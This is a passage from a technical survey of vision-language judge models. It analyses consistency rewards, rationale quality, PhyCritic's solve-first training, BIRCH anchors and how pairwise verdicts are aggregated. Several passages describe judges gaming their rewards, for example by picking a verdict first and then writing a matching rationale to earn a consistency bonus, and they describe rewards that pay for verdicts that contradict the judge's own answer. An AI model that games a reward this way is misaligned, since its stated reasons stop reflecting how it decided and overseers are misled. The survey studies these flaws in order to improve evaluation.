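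Zhang and colleagues report that removing the consistency reward led to significant hallucination and made it hard to get stable results, whichever algorithm they used. This finding is a good reason to keep the reward, but it doesn't show how many mismatches the reward prevents.

The checker also can't detect when a coherent rationale rests on a false observation. In the park example, a judge might write that the photograph has no bench, so the inscription in Answer B must be invented, and choose Answer A. The observation is false, but the output still earns the full 2.0 because the rationale supports the verdict and the verdict is right. MJ1's verification chain has a similar gap because it compares claims with the judge's own written observations.

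A rationale that compares only surface features, or that justifies a verdict already chosen, can also pass the check. A judge that guesses earns 1.0 on average if its rationales never match its verdicts and 1.25 if they always do, so it can earn the bonus by choosing first and then writing a matching rationale.

Asking the checker whether the rationale is sound would be a stricter test, but models may not be good at it. In the study of human feedback, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini assess 49 critiques of text answers. It judged 49 percent of them correctly when asked directly and 86 percent when it compared their main points with a human critique. Seeing the image may not solve the problem either. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept answers to visual questions fixed and varied the accompanying explanations. Across 14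 judges, ordinary plausible explanations were on average about as misleading as deliberately persuasive arguments.

### Supporting evidence from visual question answering

Two studies measured how training that rewards only the final answer affects the agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer. Their models answered visual questions rather than judging pairs of answers, so the studies support R1-Reward's observation only indirectly.

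Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after training with plain GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini to check whether the model's reasoning agreed with its final answers. On MathVista, a set of visual math problems, accuracy rose from 68.0 to 70.4 percent while agreement fell from 85.2 to 81.3 percent. On MMVU, which asks questions about videos, agreement fell from 82.3 to 79.7 percent and accuracy from 61.3 to 60.8 percent. Human experts found similar declines in agreement, but they checked only 50 answers per benchmark, and the declines amounted to three answers on one benchmark and two on the other.

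The more common mismatch was correct reasoning with a wrong answer. This occurred in 18.4 percent of the MMVU outputs from Video-R1-7B, another model trained with reinforcement learning, while only 2.5 percent had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. A reward for the final answer penalizes outputs with wrong answers, so accidental reinforcement of bad reasoning can't fully explain the mismatches. Huang and colleagues point out that the penalty also falls on the correct reasoning in these outputs, which may further weaken its connection to the answer.

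One training method keeps the model's reasoning, shuffles the answer options and asks for the answer again. It gives the largest bonus only when both answers are right. After this training, agreement reached 87.5 percent on MathVista and 82.8 percent on MMVU, slightly above the levels before reinforcement learning.

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) also rewarded the quality of the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several rewards and tested it on five benchmarks. In the last column, an answer counts only if it is correct and the reasoning supports it.

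| Reward in training | Accuracy (%) | Correct and supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| Final answer only | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Final answer and a separate score for each rollout's reasoning | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Final answer and a ranking of the correct rollouts | 55.9 | 54.7 |

Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost none of that gain came from answers that the reasoning supported. Between training steps 60 and 140, the share of all outputs with inconsistent reasoning rose from 6 to 19 percent.

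In the ranking method, a text model compares all the correct rollouts for a question. If it ranks one of four rollouts first, ties two in the middle and ranks one last, their total rewards are 1.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Rollouts with wrong answers get 0, so good reasoning increases the reward only when the answer is right, as in R1-Reward. However, the ranking model isn't given the image, so it can easily fail to detect an observation that is plausible but false.

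These rates also depend on the checker. *AutoRubric* (2025) reports that human reviewers examined 100 of its checker's decisions and found that the checker caught over 85 percent of the mismatches, and that over 90 percent of those it flagged were real. Simpler methods miss more. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) used fixed rules to extract answers from models' reasoning, but only 34 percent of the reasoning texts stated an answer explicitly. In some of the mismatches it found, the model had restarted the task after its reasoning and answered from the image, so a mismatch can be a correction.

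### Rationales that check nothing

Detecting surface comparisons requires a standard for what a good rationale should mention. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one for text judges in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split human raters' explanations into separate reasons and had a model count how many appeared in a judge's rationale.

In one example, a user wants ads of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both choose the right response. In its rationale, o3 points out that the other response is too long and never names the product, and the rationale matches three of the four human reasons. o3-mini praises the emojis and notes that the better response is labeled "Under 100 Characters", but doesn't check its length. Its rationale matches none of the human reasons.

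Training on verdicts alone made rationales worse. The average share of human reasons that a judge recovered fell from 25 to 21 percent, while the share of its own reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. The researchers think this means the judge often picks a winner before giving reasons, but one-sided praise could also come from a judge that never looked for faults.

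They then multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching the human reasons. This raised the recovered share to 37 percent and nearly eliminated one-sided praise. It also improved the verdicts. The larger of two judges averaged 84.6 percent accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3 percent with the verdict reward alone. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge's verdicts stopped following from its rationales.

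A rationale gets no credit for a valid reason that the human raters left out, so a low score doesn't prove that it lacks substance. This training also needs written human explanations, which most preference datasets lack. The evidence that vision-language judges make surface comparisons consists mostly of examples, such as the rationale about style that Lin and colleagues show.

### Rationales written to fit a choice

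Some judges name the winner before giving their reasons, as LLaVA-Critic does in its pairwise example, so the reasons cannot affect the verdict. If the reasons come first, researchers need an experiment to find out whether they affect it.

One test adds irrelevant labels to the answers. *The Silent Judge* (2025) told text judges that one response was from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the dates. On a set of creative writing, this shifted GPT-4o's verdicts toward the "new" response by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 4. The judges' rationales never gave the date as a reason and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. A broader study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), also found that text judges rarely mentioned such cues, although some open models occasionally did.

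In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had text judges compare pairs of summaries with no labels, true labels, false labels or meaningless badges. The labels affected both the judges' rankings and their explanations. They had less effect when the judge first had to write notes citing passages from the source, then score the summaries from those notes without changing the notes.

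These experiments show that a rationale can leave out something that influenced the verdict. They don't show that the judge chose before it wrote the rationale, since a label might affect the verdict by making the analysis more favorable. Removing the rationale tests more directly whether it affects the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that weaker text judges often became less consistent without written reasoning, while a few strong models stayed stable or improved slightly on difficult comparisons. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that suppressing the reasoning helped some vision-language models answer questions and hurt others. Rationales therefore influence some models' choices, but it is unclear how often they influence the verdicts of vision-language judges.

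### Judging by a named criterion

Changing the criterion a vision-language judge is told to apply gives indirect evidence about how it reaches its verdicts. If one answer is more complete and the other more accurate, a judge that follows its instructions should change its verdict when the criterion changes from completeness to accuracy.

In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models this way. Three annotators compared each pair of responses on one criterion at a time, and the final set has 1,425 judgments on 425 prompts. The researchers instructed each model to consider only the named criterion and to justify its choice before giving a verdict. They removed pairs on which three strong models all agreed about overall quality, so the remaining pairs are harder than usual.

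The table gives each judge's accuracy, in percent, on the 299 open-ended prompts. When two criteria conflict, a judge must be right on both to count as correct. The three judges in the middle rows started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Judge | Single criterion | Two conflicting criteria | All criteria for a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4 | 17.3 | 9.4 |
| R1-Reward | 55.8 | 20.4 | 17.7 |
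| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 55.7 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 55.2 | 8.4 | 18.1 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 43.1 | 32.8 |

The trained judges did worse than chance on conflicting criteria, where random guesses would be right on both 25 percent of the time. They often preferred the same response under both criteria. UnifiedReward changed its preference on only 16.5 percent of the prompts with a conflict.

The higher scores in the last column don't necessarily mean that training taught the judges to use the criteria. About 31 percent of the prompts have no conflict, so a judge that ignored the criteria and picked the better response on half of those prompts would score nearly 16 percent.

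On the other 126 prompts, which test reasoning, all three trained judges handled conflicts worse than the base model. But they improved at judging how well responses referred to the image. R1-Reward's accuracy on that criterion rose from 51.7 to 60.7 percent on open-ended prompts and from 46.9 to 58.0 percent on reasoning prompts. Xiong and colleagues attribute the mixed results to training on prompts with little variety and labels that record only an overall preference.

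If a judge discusses accuracy in one rationale and completeness in another but always picks the same response, its stated reasons probably don't determine its verdict. However, *Multi-Crit* scores only the verdicts, and the judge may also have ignored the given criterion in its rationale.

### The quality of written critiques

*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) scored the critiques themselves. The benchmark has 4,471 model responses to more than 500 kinds of visual tasks. GPT-4o, given the known or reference answer, wrote a reference critique of each response. GPT-4.1 then scored other models' critiques against the reference critique, which counted as an 8 out of 10. Most of the critiques concern a single response, so the results apply only indirectly to pairwise rationales.

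Models that distinguished right responses from wrong ones with nearly the same accuracy could get very different scores for their written critiques. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were right 82.9 and 83.4 percent of the time, but their critiques scored 8.2 and 6.9 on average. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 90.0 percent of the time, but its critiques averaged 7.9, lower than the 8.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right 86.5 percent of the time.

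Length probably accounts for some of these differences. Zeng and colleagues found that longer critiques tended to score higher, and that only models with long critiques averaged above 8. They suggest that this is why the 32B model beat the 72B one. Longer critiques may contain more checking, but GPT-4.1 may also give higher scores for length itself, and the study didn't compare critiques of equal length. A developer who used such scores as a training reward could therefore end up with a judge that writes longer critiques but doesn't check the answers more thoroughly.

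## Whether the judge should solve the question first

The judge in the park example could answer the question correctly, but it preferred an answer that contradicted its own. An obvious remedy is to have the judge solve the question first and compare the candidates with its own answer.

### Judges that contradict their own answers

Zou and colleagues also describe an image of an open book. The question is about the text at the top of the left page. Answer A gives the title, "Traditions and Foods of the Orthodox Catholic Church". Answer B describes both pages at length, places that title on the right page, and gives a photo caption as its answer. When GPT-4o answered the question itself, it gave the title. When it judged the two answers, it repeated the false claim that the title was on the right page and chose Answer B.

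In another example, an image shows a black cat on a black laptop, and one of the two captions calls the laptop silver. Phi-4-multimodal correctly wrote "black laptop" in its own caption, but when it judged the pair, it criticized the accurate caption for leaving out the laptop's silver color.

In both cases the judge repeated a false claim from a candidate answer as a fact about the image. Reading the candidates may therefore change how a model describes the image, as well as how much weight it gives to accuracy.

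Zou and colleagues say such contradictions are common but give examples, not a rate. The best estimate for a vision-language judge comes from Park and colleagues' altered answers, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose wrongly on 16.4 percent of pairs despite answering the direct question correctly. For text judges, *S2J* (2025) reports that models misjudged between 14.9 and 35.2 percent of the pairs whose problems they had solved. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent, so these models used some of what they knew. When the researchers supplied the true answer, accuracy rose to about 95 percent, which suggests that the models could compare answers well when they had a correct one to check against.

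### Solving and judging in text models

In early tests, text models did poorly at judging answers to hard problems. *LiveBench* (2024) found high error rates when they graded answers to competition math and logic puzzles. Judging a pair seems easier than solving a problem, because the right answer is already given and a guess is right half the time. Yet in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), no judge exceeded 70 percent on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, where guessing would give 50.

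*JudgeBench* (2024) compared how accurately models judged pairs of one right and one wrong answer with how accurately they solved the same problems. The two accuracies were close, except in coding, where models solved better than they judged. GPT-4o solved 54.6 percent of the problems. If it had judged all of those correctly and guessed on the rest, it would have scored 54.6 + 45.4/2, or about 77 percent. A judge whose accuracy only matches its solving rate therefore falls short of what its solving ability should allow.

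A simple model helps explain this. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) treats a judge without a reference answer as a hidden solver, which forms its own answer and checks the candidate against it. The same idea can be extended to pairs. Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and let m be the probability that, when its answer is wrong, it matches the wrong candidate. If the judge picks the candidate that matches its own answer and guesses when neither does, then

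accuracy = c + (1 − c)(1 − m)/2

With c at 0.546, accuracy is 77 percent if the judge never makes the same mistake as the candidate and 54.6 percent if it always does. GPT-4o wrote all the answers in *JudgeBench*'s main set, so as a judge it probably made many of the same mistakes. That would explain why its two scores were close, though it explains less about the other models' scores.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between solving and judging question by question. Eleven text models each answered questions from 21 tasks, then judged whether a weaker model's answers to the same questions were correct. The models judged far better on questions they had answered correctly themselves. On MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 88.8 on the questions it had answered correctly and 32.7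 on the others.

Much of this gap came from most judges being too ready to call an answer correct, rather than from what they knew. The questions a judge can solve tend to be easier, so the weaker model was also more likely to get them right, and calling its answer correct was more often accurate. Lin and colleagues removed this effect by computing the correlation between solving and judging with the correctness of the judged answer held fixed. The remaining correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset, and below 0.5 in all of them.

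Giving each judge its own answer as a reference raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better verdicts, because a judge that copies its own mistakes into its verdicts also has one. When the judge's own answer was right and the other model's was wrong, scores on MMLU Pro rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. When the judge's own answer was wrong, its verdicts got worse. Overall, the method helped on MMLU Pro only for judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly. The study covered only judgments of single answers.

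### How PhyCritic works

*PhyCritic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language judge, also called PhyCritic, to solve the question before comparing answers. The judge evaluates answers about the physical world, such as what a robot should do next or whether a car should stop. Training starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and has two stages, both using GRPO.

In the warm-up stage, which lasts 80 training steps, the model answers 800 questions about videos without judging any answers. It earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

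The next stage lasts 300 steps and uses 3,258 pairs of responses to questions about videos from four robotics datasets. Seven models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o checked each one against the known answer. Every pair has one correct and one incorrect response, and the researchers balanced the lengths. In each rollout, the judge does the following:

1. It reads the question, the video and both responses.
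2. It writes its own reasoning and its own answer.
3. It compares the two responses, using its own answer as a reference point.
4. It names the better response.

In one example, a video shows someone cooking vegetables, and the question is what the next step is. Response 1 is to press the oven's start button, and Response 2 is to push the baking tray into the oven. PhyCritic first writes that the tray is inside and the door is closed, and answers that the next step is to press the start button. It then chooses Response 1.

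Another example shows how answering the question first can help a judge. A driver approaches a stopped delivery truck, and the two responses are to wait and to continue, which is labeled correct. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged both responses accurate, although they are incompatible, and chose waiting because that response was more comprehensive. PhyCritic first answered "continue" itself, then chose the response that matched.

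But PhyCritic reads both responses before it writes its own answer, so that answer is not independent of them. In the driving example, its reasoning makes the same points as the response it prefers, that the road ahead is clear and that no sign requires the driver to stop. Zheng and colleagues found this problem with text judges in 2023. When they told a judge to solve a math problem before grading, it often made the same mistake as the answers in its prompt. They then had the judge solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing the answers, and added its solution to the grading prompt.

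### What the reward pays for

PhyCritic's reward in the judging stage is

reward = 0.2 × own answer + 0.7 × verdict + 0.1 × format

The own-answer term is 1 if the judge's answer matches the known one, and the verdict term is 1 if the verdict matches the preference label. The format term can be 0, 0.5 or 1. A well-formatted rollout has four possible rewards:

| Own answer | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
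| Right | Right | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 |

The reward adds 0.2 for a right answer and 0.7 for a right verdict independently, and no term checks whether the verdict follows from the answer. In the oven example, a rollout that answers "push the tray in" but then prefers the response about the start button gets 0.8, even though its verdict contradicts its answer. A rollout that follows the same wrong answer to the wrong verdict gets only 0.1. A rollout that solves the question and then picks Response 1 for its style gets the full 1.0.

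The reward indirectly encourages the judge to pick the response that agrees with its own answer. Each pair has exactly one correct response, so a judge whose own answers are usually right will receive more reward if it picks this way. But it would be rewarded just as much for using any shortcut that predicts the label equally well.

The own-answer term could also improve the judge without affecting how it reaches its verdicts. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group choose the right response, and four of them also have the right answer. If only the verdict were rewarded, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. With the own-answer term, the rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. These are as large as the advantages in a group whose verdicts are evenly split. The model can therefore keep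 learning from pairs it already judges correctly and from pairs it always misjudges.

### Results on PhyCritic-Bench

To test the judge, the researchers built PhyCritic-Bench, which has 225 pairs of responses about robotics and driving. As in *JudgeBench*, both responses in a pair come from the same model, one correct and one incorrect. PhyCritic scored 68.0 percent, compared with 51.6 for the model it started from, 64.7 for GPT-4o and 78.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

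Nearly all of the improvement came on pairs from the four datasets that also supplied the training videos. The published percentages imply that 153 of the pairs come from these datasets, and the number of correct verdicts on them rose from 77 to 111. The other 72 pairs come from a dataset of robot failures and a dataset of driving videos, where the number rose only from 39 to 42. Three more correct verdicts are weak support for the claim by Xiong and colleagues that PhyCritic's judgment generalizes to these unseen areas.

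PhyCritic's gains on general benchmarks were small, with accuracy rising from 53.2 to 57.3 percent on VL-RewardBench and from 64.0 to 65.9 percent on Multimodal RewardBench. In the paper's printed example from VL-RewardBench, PhyCritic follows a different prompt and doesn't write its own answer first, so the gain on that benchmark may come from judge training in general. The subject of the training pairs also seems to matter a great deal, since a version of UnifiedReward with the same starting model, trained on general preference data, scored 73.8 percent on VL-RewardBench but only 52.4 percent on PhyCritic-Bench.

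The next table shows what happened when the researchers changed the training. The middle column shows the model's accuracy when it answers questions itself on the CosmosReason1-Bench benchmark. All figures are percentages.

| Version | PhyCritic-Bench | Own answers | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 |
| Solving practice alone | 52.7 | 63.1 | 53.0 |
| Critic training alone | 62.2 | 57.1 | 54.0 |
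| Both kinds mixed throughout | 66.7 | 60.2 | 55.5 |
| PhyCritic | 68.0 | 63.9 | 57.3 |
| Without self-reference | 64.4 | 62.6 | 56.6 |
| Without the own-answer reward | 65.8 | 63.5 | 56.5 |
| Without written criteria | 63.9 | 62.0 | 55.1 |

Practice at solving problems made the model much better at answering questions but hardly changed its judging, which fits the weak link between solving and judging that Lin and colleagues found in text models. In the LLaVA-Critic-R1 experiments, models trained only to solve problems often became worse judges. Critic training alone raised PhyCritic-Bench accuracy by 10.6 points, or 24 more correct verdicts, which is too much to attribute to chance.

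The evidence that the judge should solve the question first is much weaker. Removing self-reference lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, which is eight verdicts. With 225 pairs and an accuracy near 68 percent, the standard error of a single score is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 225) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 points. Since both versions judged the same pairs, what matters is how many verdicts differed between them. If 40 did, the full version must have been right on 24 of those and the other version on 16. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Removing the written criteria, such as truthfulness and logical validity, cost slightly more than removing self-reference, at 4.1 points.

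The own-answer reward has even less support. The researchers also tried other weights for it, reducing the verdict's weight to keep the total the same:

| Weight of own answer | PhyCritic-Bench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.8 | 58.6 |
| 0.2 | 68.0 | 57.3 |
| 0.3 | 66.2 | 57.2 |
| 0.4 | 65.3 | 56.4 |

The weight of 0.2 for the own-answer reward was chosen because it gave the best balance across these benchmarks. Runs with the other three weights average 65.8 percent on PhyCritic-Bench, the same as the version with no own-answer reward. The 2.2-point benefit in the main comparison may therefore come from choosing the best of several similar runs. The comparison of versions with and without self-reference has the same problem, because it also uses the run with the best weight.

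Both versions with weaker self-reference scored lower than PhyCritic on all three benchmarks. A modest real benefit is therefore plausible, but confirming it would require a larger benchmark or repeated training runs.

### Right answers and right verdicts

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether PhyCritic's verdicts were more often right when its own answers were right. They used a chi-square test, which compares the number of cases in each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong verdict with the number expected if the two were unrelated. The statistic was 51 after the warm-up and 162 after the full training, both far too large to be due to chance. They conclude that a judge should "solve before judging".

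An association like this can arise even if the judge ignores its own answer. Some questions are easier than others, and an easy question makes both a right answer and a right verdict more likely. Suppose a judge faces 100 easy and 100 hard questions. On the easy ones, its answer and its verdict are each right 90 percent of the time, independently of each other. On the hard ones, its answer is right 30 percent of the time and its verdict is a coin toss. The expected totals are

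| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer right | 96 | 24 |
| Own answer wrong | 44 | 36 |

The judge's verdict is right 80 percent of the time when its own answer to the question is right, and 55 percent of the time when its answer is wrong. The chi-square statistic is about 14, and a value that large would occur less than once in a thousand times if the two were unrelated. But among questions of equal difficulty, whether the judge's answer is right has no effect on whether its verdict is right.

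Difficulty may not account for the whole association after training. If the test used the 225 benchmark pairs, a statistic of 162 would correspond to a correlation of √(162/225), or about 0.85. Difficulty could not easily produce a correlation that high in the simple model, where the judge guesses on the hardest questions. It could if some questions consistently misled the judge, making both its answer and its verdict wrong.

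PhyCritic's preference between the responses could also influence its own answer. Because it reads the responses first, it may in effect choose one and then give that response's answer as its own. Its answer and verdict would then nearly always be right or wrong together, and training could strengthen this habit as easily as it could strengthen genuine comparison.

Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the judge's own answer with the other response's answer, leaving everything else unchanged, and letting the judge continue. If its verdicts changed, the written answer would be influencing them. Having the judge write its answer without seeing the responses would also rule out copying.

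### An own answer as a reference

Zou and colleagues tested self-generated references without any training. Their procedure resembles Zheng and colleagues' method. The model first answers the question without seeing the candidates, then judges the pair using its own answer as a reference. Zou and colleagues compared this with ordinary judging and with their own method, BIRCH. The table gives percent accuracy for five of the eight judges.

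| Judge | *MLLM-as-a-Judge*: no reference | Own answer | BIRCH | VL-RewardBench: no reference | Own answer | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.1 | 75.8 | 61.1 | 60.4 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6 | 69.2 | 73.4 | 57.6 | 59.2 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 63.2 | 75.1 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 64.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 66.2 | 71.2 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 60.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 59.5 | 44.8 | 46.6 | 47.3 |

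The judge's own answer raised accuracy for three of the eight judges on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and six of the eight on VL-RewardBench. It lowered accuracy in some other cases, but no change was larger than about 3 points.

The reference did correct the errors in the examples described earlier. With its own answer in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the right title for the book, and Phi-4-multimodal recognized that the laptop was not silver. But the reference also led judges to reject true details that it didn't include. In one case, both answers correctly identified the make of a car as Volkswagen, and the better one added that the car was probably electric or hybrid because it was plugged into a charger. Gemini 2.5 Flash's own answer, which it used as the reference, included only the make. It therefore called the extra detail unsupported by the image and chose the shorter answer.

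GPT-4o's results on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* show both effects. The own answer reduced its informativeness bias from 59.0 to 48.9 points. Accuracy rose from 26.3 to 31.8 percent on pairs where the fuller answer was wrong, and fell from 85.3 to 80.7 percent where it was right. The fuller answer was wrong in 32 percent of the pairs, so the overall change was

0.32 × 5.5 − 0.68 × 4.6 ≈ −1.4 points

GPT-4o's loss of accuracy therefore depends partly on the benchmark. By the same arithmetic, using its own answer as a reference would have raised its accuracy if the fuller answer had been wrong in more than about 46 percent of the pairs. This may be one reason why PhyCritic did better with self-reference, since its test pairs always contain one wrong final answer. PhyCritic was also trained to use its own answer as a reference, while GPT-4o was only prompted to.

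### BIRCH

BIRCH makes the reference from the candidate answers, so that the reference covers their details. In the first call, the judge corrects each answer against the image, removes claims that the image doesn't support, and notes why. For a picture of an airplane, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the image does not confirm the exact model. The judge then merges the corrected answers into a single text, called the anchor. In a second call, it compares the original answers with the anchor and gives its verdict. *RevisEval* (2024) had earlier done something similar for text, revising the response under evaluation to make a reference.

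BIRCH improved every judge on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. An extra look at the image doesn't seem enough to explain these gains, because GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5 to 65.8 percent when it first wrote a caption of the image and used that to judge. BIRCH's advantage probably comes from checking the specific claims in the answers. MJ1, Kumar and colleagues' judge, also checks claims, but only against its own earlier observations.

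BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.3 to 90.1 percent on pairs where the fuller answer was right, and from 26.3 to 45.3 percent on pairs where it was wrong. The second gain is large, but 45.3 percent is still worse than guessing.

The way BIRCH makes the anchor may preserve some of the bias. A fuller answer contributes more text to the anchor, so it may resemble the anchor more closely even after the judge has corrected its errors. The anchor can also keep a candidate's mistake. In one case, a chart showed 5,200 million likes, but one answer said 5.2 million. GPT-4o put 5.2 million in the anchor and then preferred the answer that matched it. In another case, the anchor was accurate, but the judge still chose a more detailed answer that did not address the question.

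GPT-5 rated the anchors as more accurate than the original answers. Anchors by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.4 and those by LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.7, while the original answers averaged about 3.1 and 3.2. This fits the smaller gains for LLaVA, since a judge that reads images poorly writes less accurate anchors, which are less useful for correction. BIRCH also increased the average time per pair for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

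The researchers who designed BIRCH also corrected the benchmark labels, which is a reason for caution. All the methods used the same labels, but the printed examples mostly concern answers that misdescribe the image, and corrections of that kind could favor a method that checks details against the image. A test with independently corrected labels would be more convincing.

### When the reference is wrong

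A judge that relies on its own answer will be less accurate when that answer is wrong. In the formula for pairs, accuracy falls most when the judge's wrong answer matches the wrong response. PhyCritic answers 63.9 percent of the questions on CosmosReason1-Bench correctly. If it did equally well on PhyCritic-Bench and always followed its own answer, its accuracy as a judge would be between 64 and 82 percent, depending on how often its wrong answers matched the wrong response. Its actual accuracy is 68.0 percent, near the bottom of that range. The two benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the concern that the judge often takes its answer from a response it has just read.

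Judges may be especially bad at noticing that their own answer is wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave text judges altered reference answers. The judges tended to follow their own beliefs when the reference contradicted those beliefs, but they applied an altered reference almost as accurately as the original when it matched what they believed. A reference the judge wrote itself usually matches its beliefs, so the judge may apply it even when it is wrong.

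If the judge writes its answer without seeing the candidates, it can't copy their errors, but it is more likely to omit valid details than if it writes the answer with the candidates in view. A developer could choose the method according to the type of question. Multiple-choice and numerical questions have few valid details to omit, so a separate answer seems safer. For a description of a scene, a corrected version of the candidates covers more of what the judge needs to check.

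### Open-ended questions and known answers

Open-ended questions are a problem even when the reference answer is correct, because it is only one of many acceptable answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that text judges given only reference answers gave low scores to correct answers that the references omitted. Averaging several judges doesn't fix this, because they share the error.

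In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how a reference affected text judges that looked for errors in news summaries. Showing a judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82 percent of that gain. Judges given only the reference summary did no better than judges given neither text. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. Image descriptions are more like summaries, because two accurate descriptions can mention quite different things. PhyCritic-Bench contains only questions with known answers, so its results are little evidence of how self-reference would affect judgments of descriptions.

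PhyCritic's training also needs known answers, because the own-answer reward compares the judge's answer with the correct one. Its own training pairs already have them, since the researchers used known answers to label the responses. But many preference datasets contain descriptions or conversations labeled only with a human preference. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a model might verify its own answers instead.

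Rewarding the judge's own answer may be unnecessary. The version trained without that reward still wrote its own answer before judging, and it got only five fewer of the 225 verdicts right on PhyCritic-Bench. It answered 63.5 percent of questions correctly, compared with 63.9 percent for the version with the reward. A developer could therefore train a judge to solve first using preference labels alone. However, even the version without the reward was first trained for 80 steps on questions with known answers, and its training pairs all had one correct and one incorrect response. Judges trained on open-ended pairs might learn to write vague answers that fit either response, because the reward would not discourage this.

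## Choosing among many answers and training models with pair verdicts

Developers often need to choose the best of eight or a hundred answers, but a pairwise judge compares only two at a time, so they need a rule for combining its verdicts into a single choice. Different rules can produce different winners from the same verdicts.

### From pairs to a winner

In a knockout, each comparison eliminates one answer, so choosing among N answers takes N − 1 comparisons. Wang and colleagues used a knockout bracket to have LLaVA-Critic-R1 choose among 128 answers. The model compared the answers in 64 pairs, then compared the winners in pairs, and so on for seven rounds. Xiong and colleagues used a knockout ladder for PhyCritic, in which the judge compared two answers, then compared the winner with the next answer, and so on until none remained.

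A bracket gives the best answer a better chance of winning than a ladder does. Suppose one of 32 answers is the best and the judge prefers it to any rival with probability 0.8. In a bracket it must win five comparisons, which happens with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. In a ladder it must win 31 comparisons if it enters first but only one if it enters last. Averaged over all starting positions, its chance of winning is about 12.5 percent. The difference shrinks when many of the answers are equally good.

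A judge can also compare every pair of answers. Judging each pair in both orders takes N(N − 1) calls for N answers, or 56 for eight answers and 16,256 for 128. The answer with the most wins ranks first. An answer can lose one comparison and still rank first, so a single wrong verdict does less harm than in a knockout.

Verdicts can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each answer then has one win, so win counts can't rank them. A knockout produces a winner, but it is always the answer left out of the first comparison. For example, if A and B are compared first, A wins and then loses to C.

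### Voting on a single pair

Another use of extra computation is to collect several verdicts on the same pair and take the majority. If each verdict is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a judge has a 70 percent chance of being right on a pair, taking the majority of three independent votes raises that chance to 78 percent, but it lowers a 30 percent chance to 22 percent. Voting therefore reduces random errors and strengthens systematic ones. As the number of votes grows, the judge's accuracy approaches the share of pairs on which a single vote is right more than half the time.

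In 2024, Li and colleagues found that collecting more verdicts per pair could raise or lower a model's score on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o's average over the three categories rose from 60.3 percent with one verdict to 62.7 percent with seven. Molmo-72B lost 2.6 points going from one verdict to five, and Qwen2-VL-72B also got worse. Those two models were right on fewer than half of the pairs, so their losses are unsurprising.

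Voting made R1-Reward more accurate on all three benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. With 15 verdicts per pair, its accuracy rose from 80.6 to 86.5 percent on the MM-RLHF benchmark, from 82.2 to 83.3 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, and by 4.5 points on VL-RewardBench. The MM-RLHF gain amounts to about ten pairs, and five verdicts were enough for most of it. Accuracy rose from 64.8 to 73.7 percent on the reasoning questions in VL-RewardBench but fell from 83.1 to 81.3 percent on the math questions in Multimodal RewardBench.

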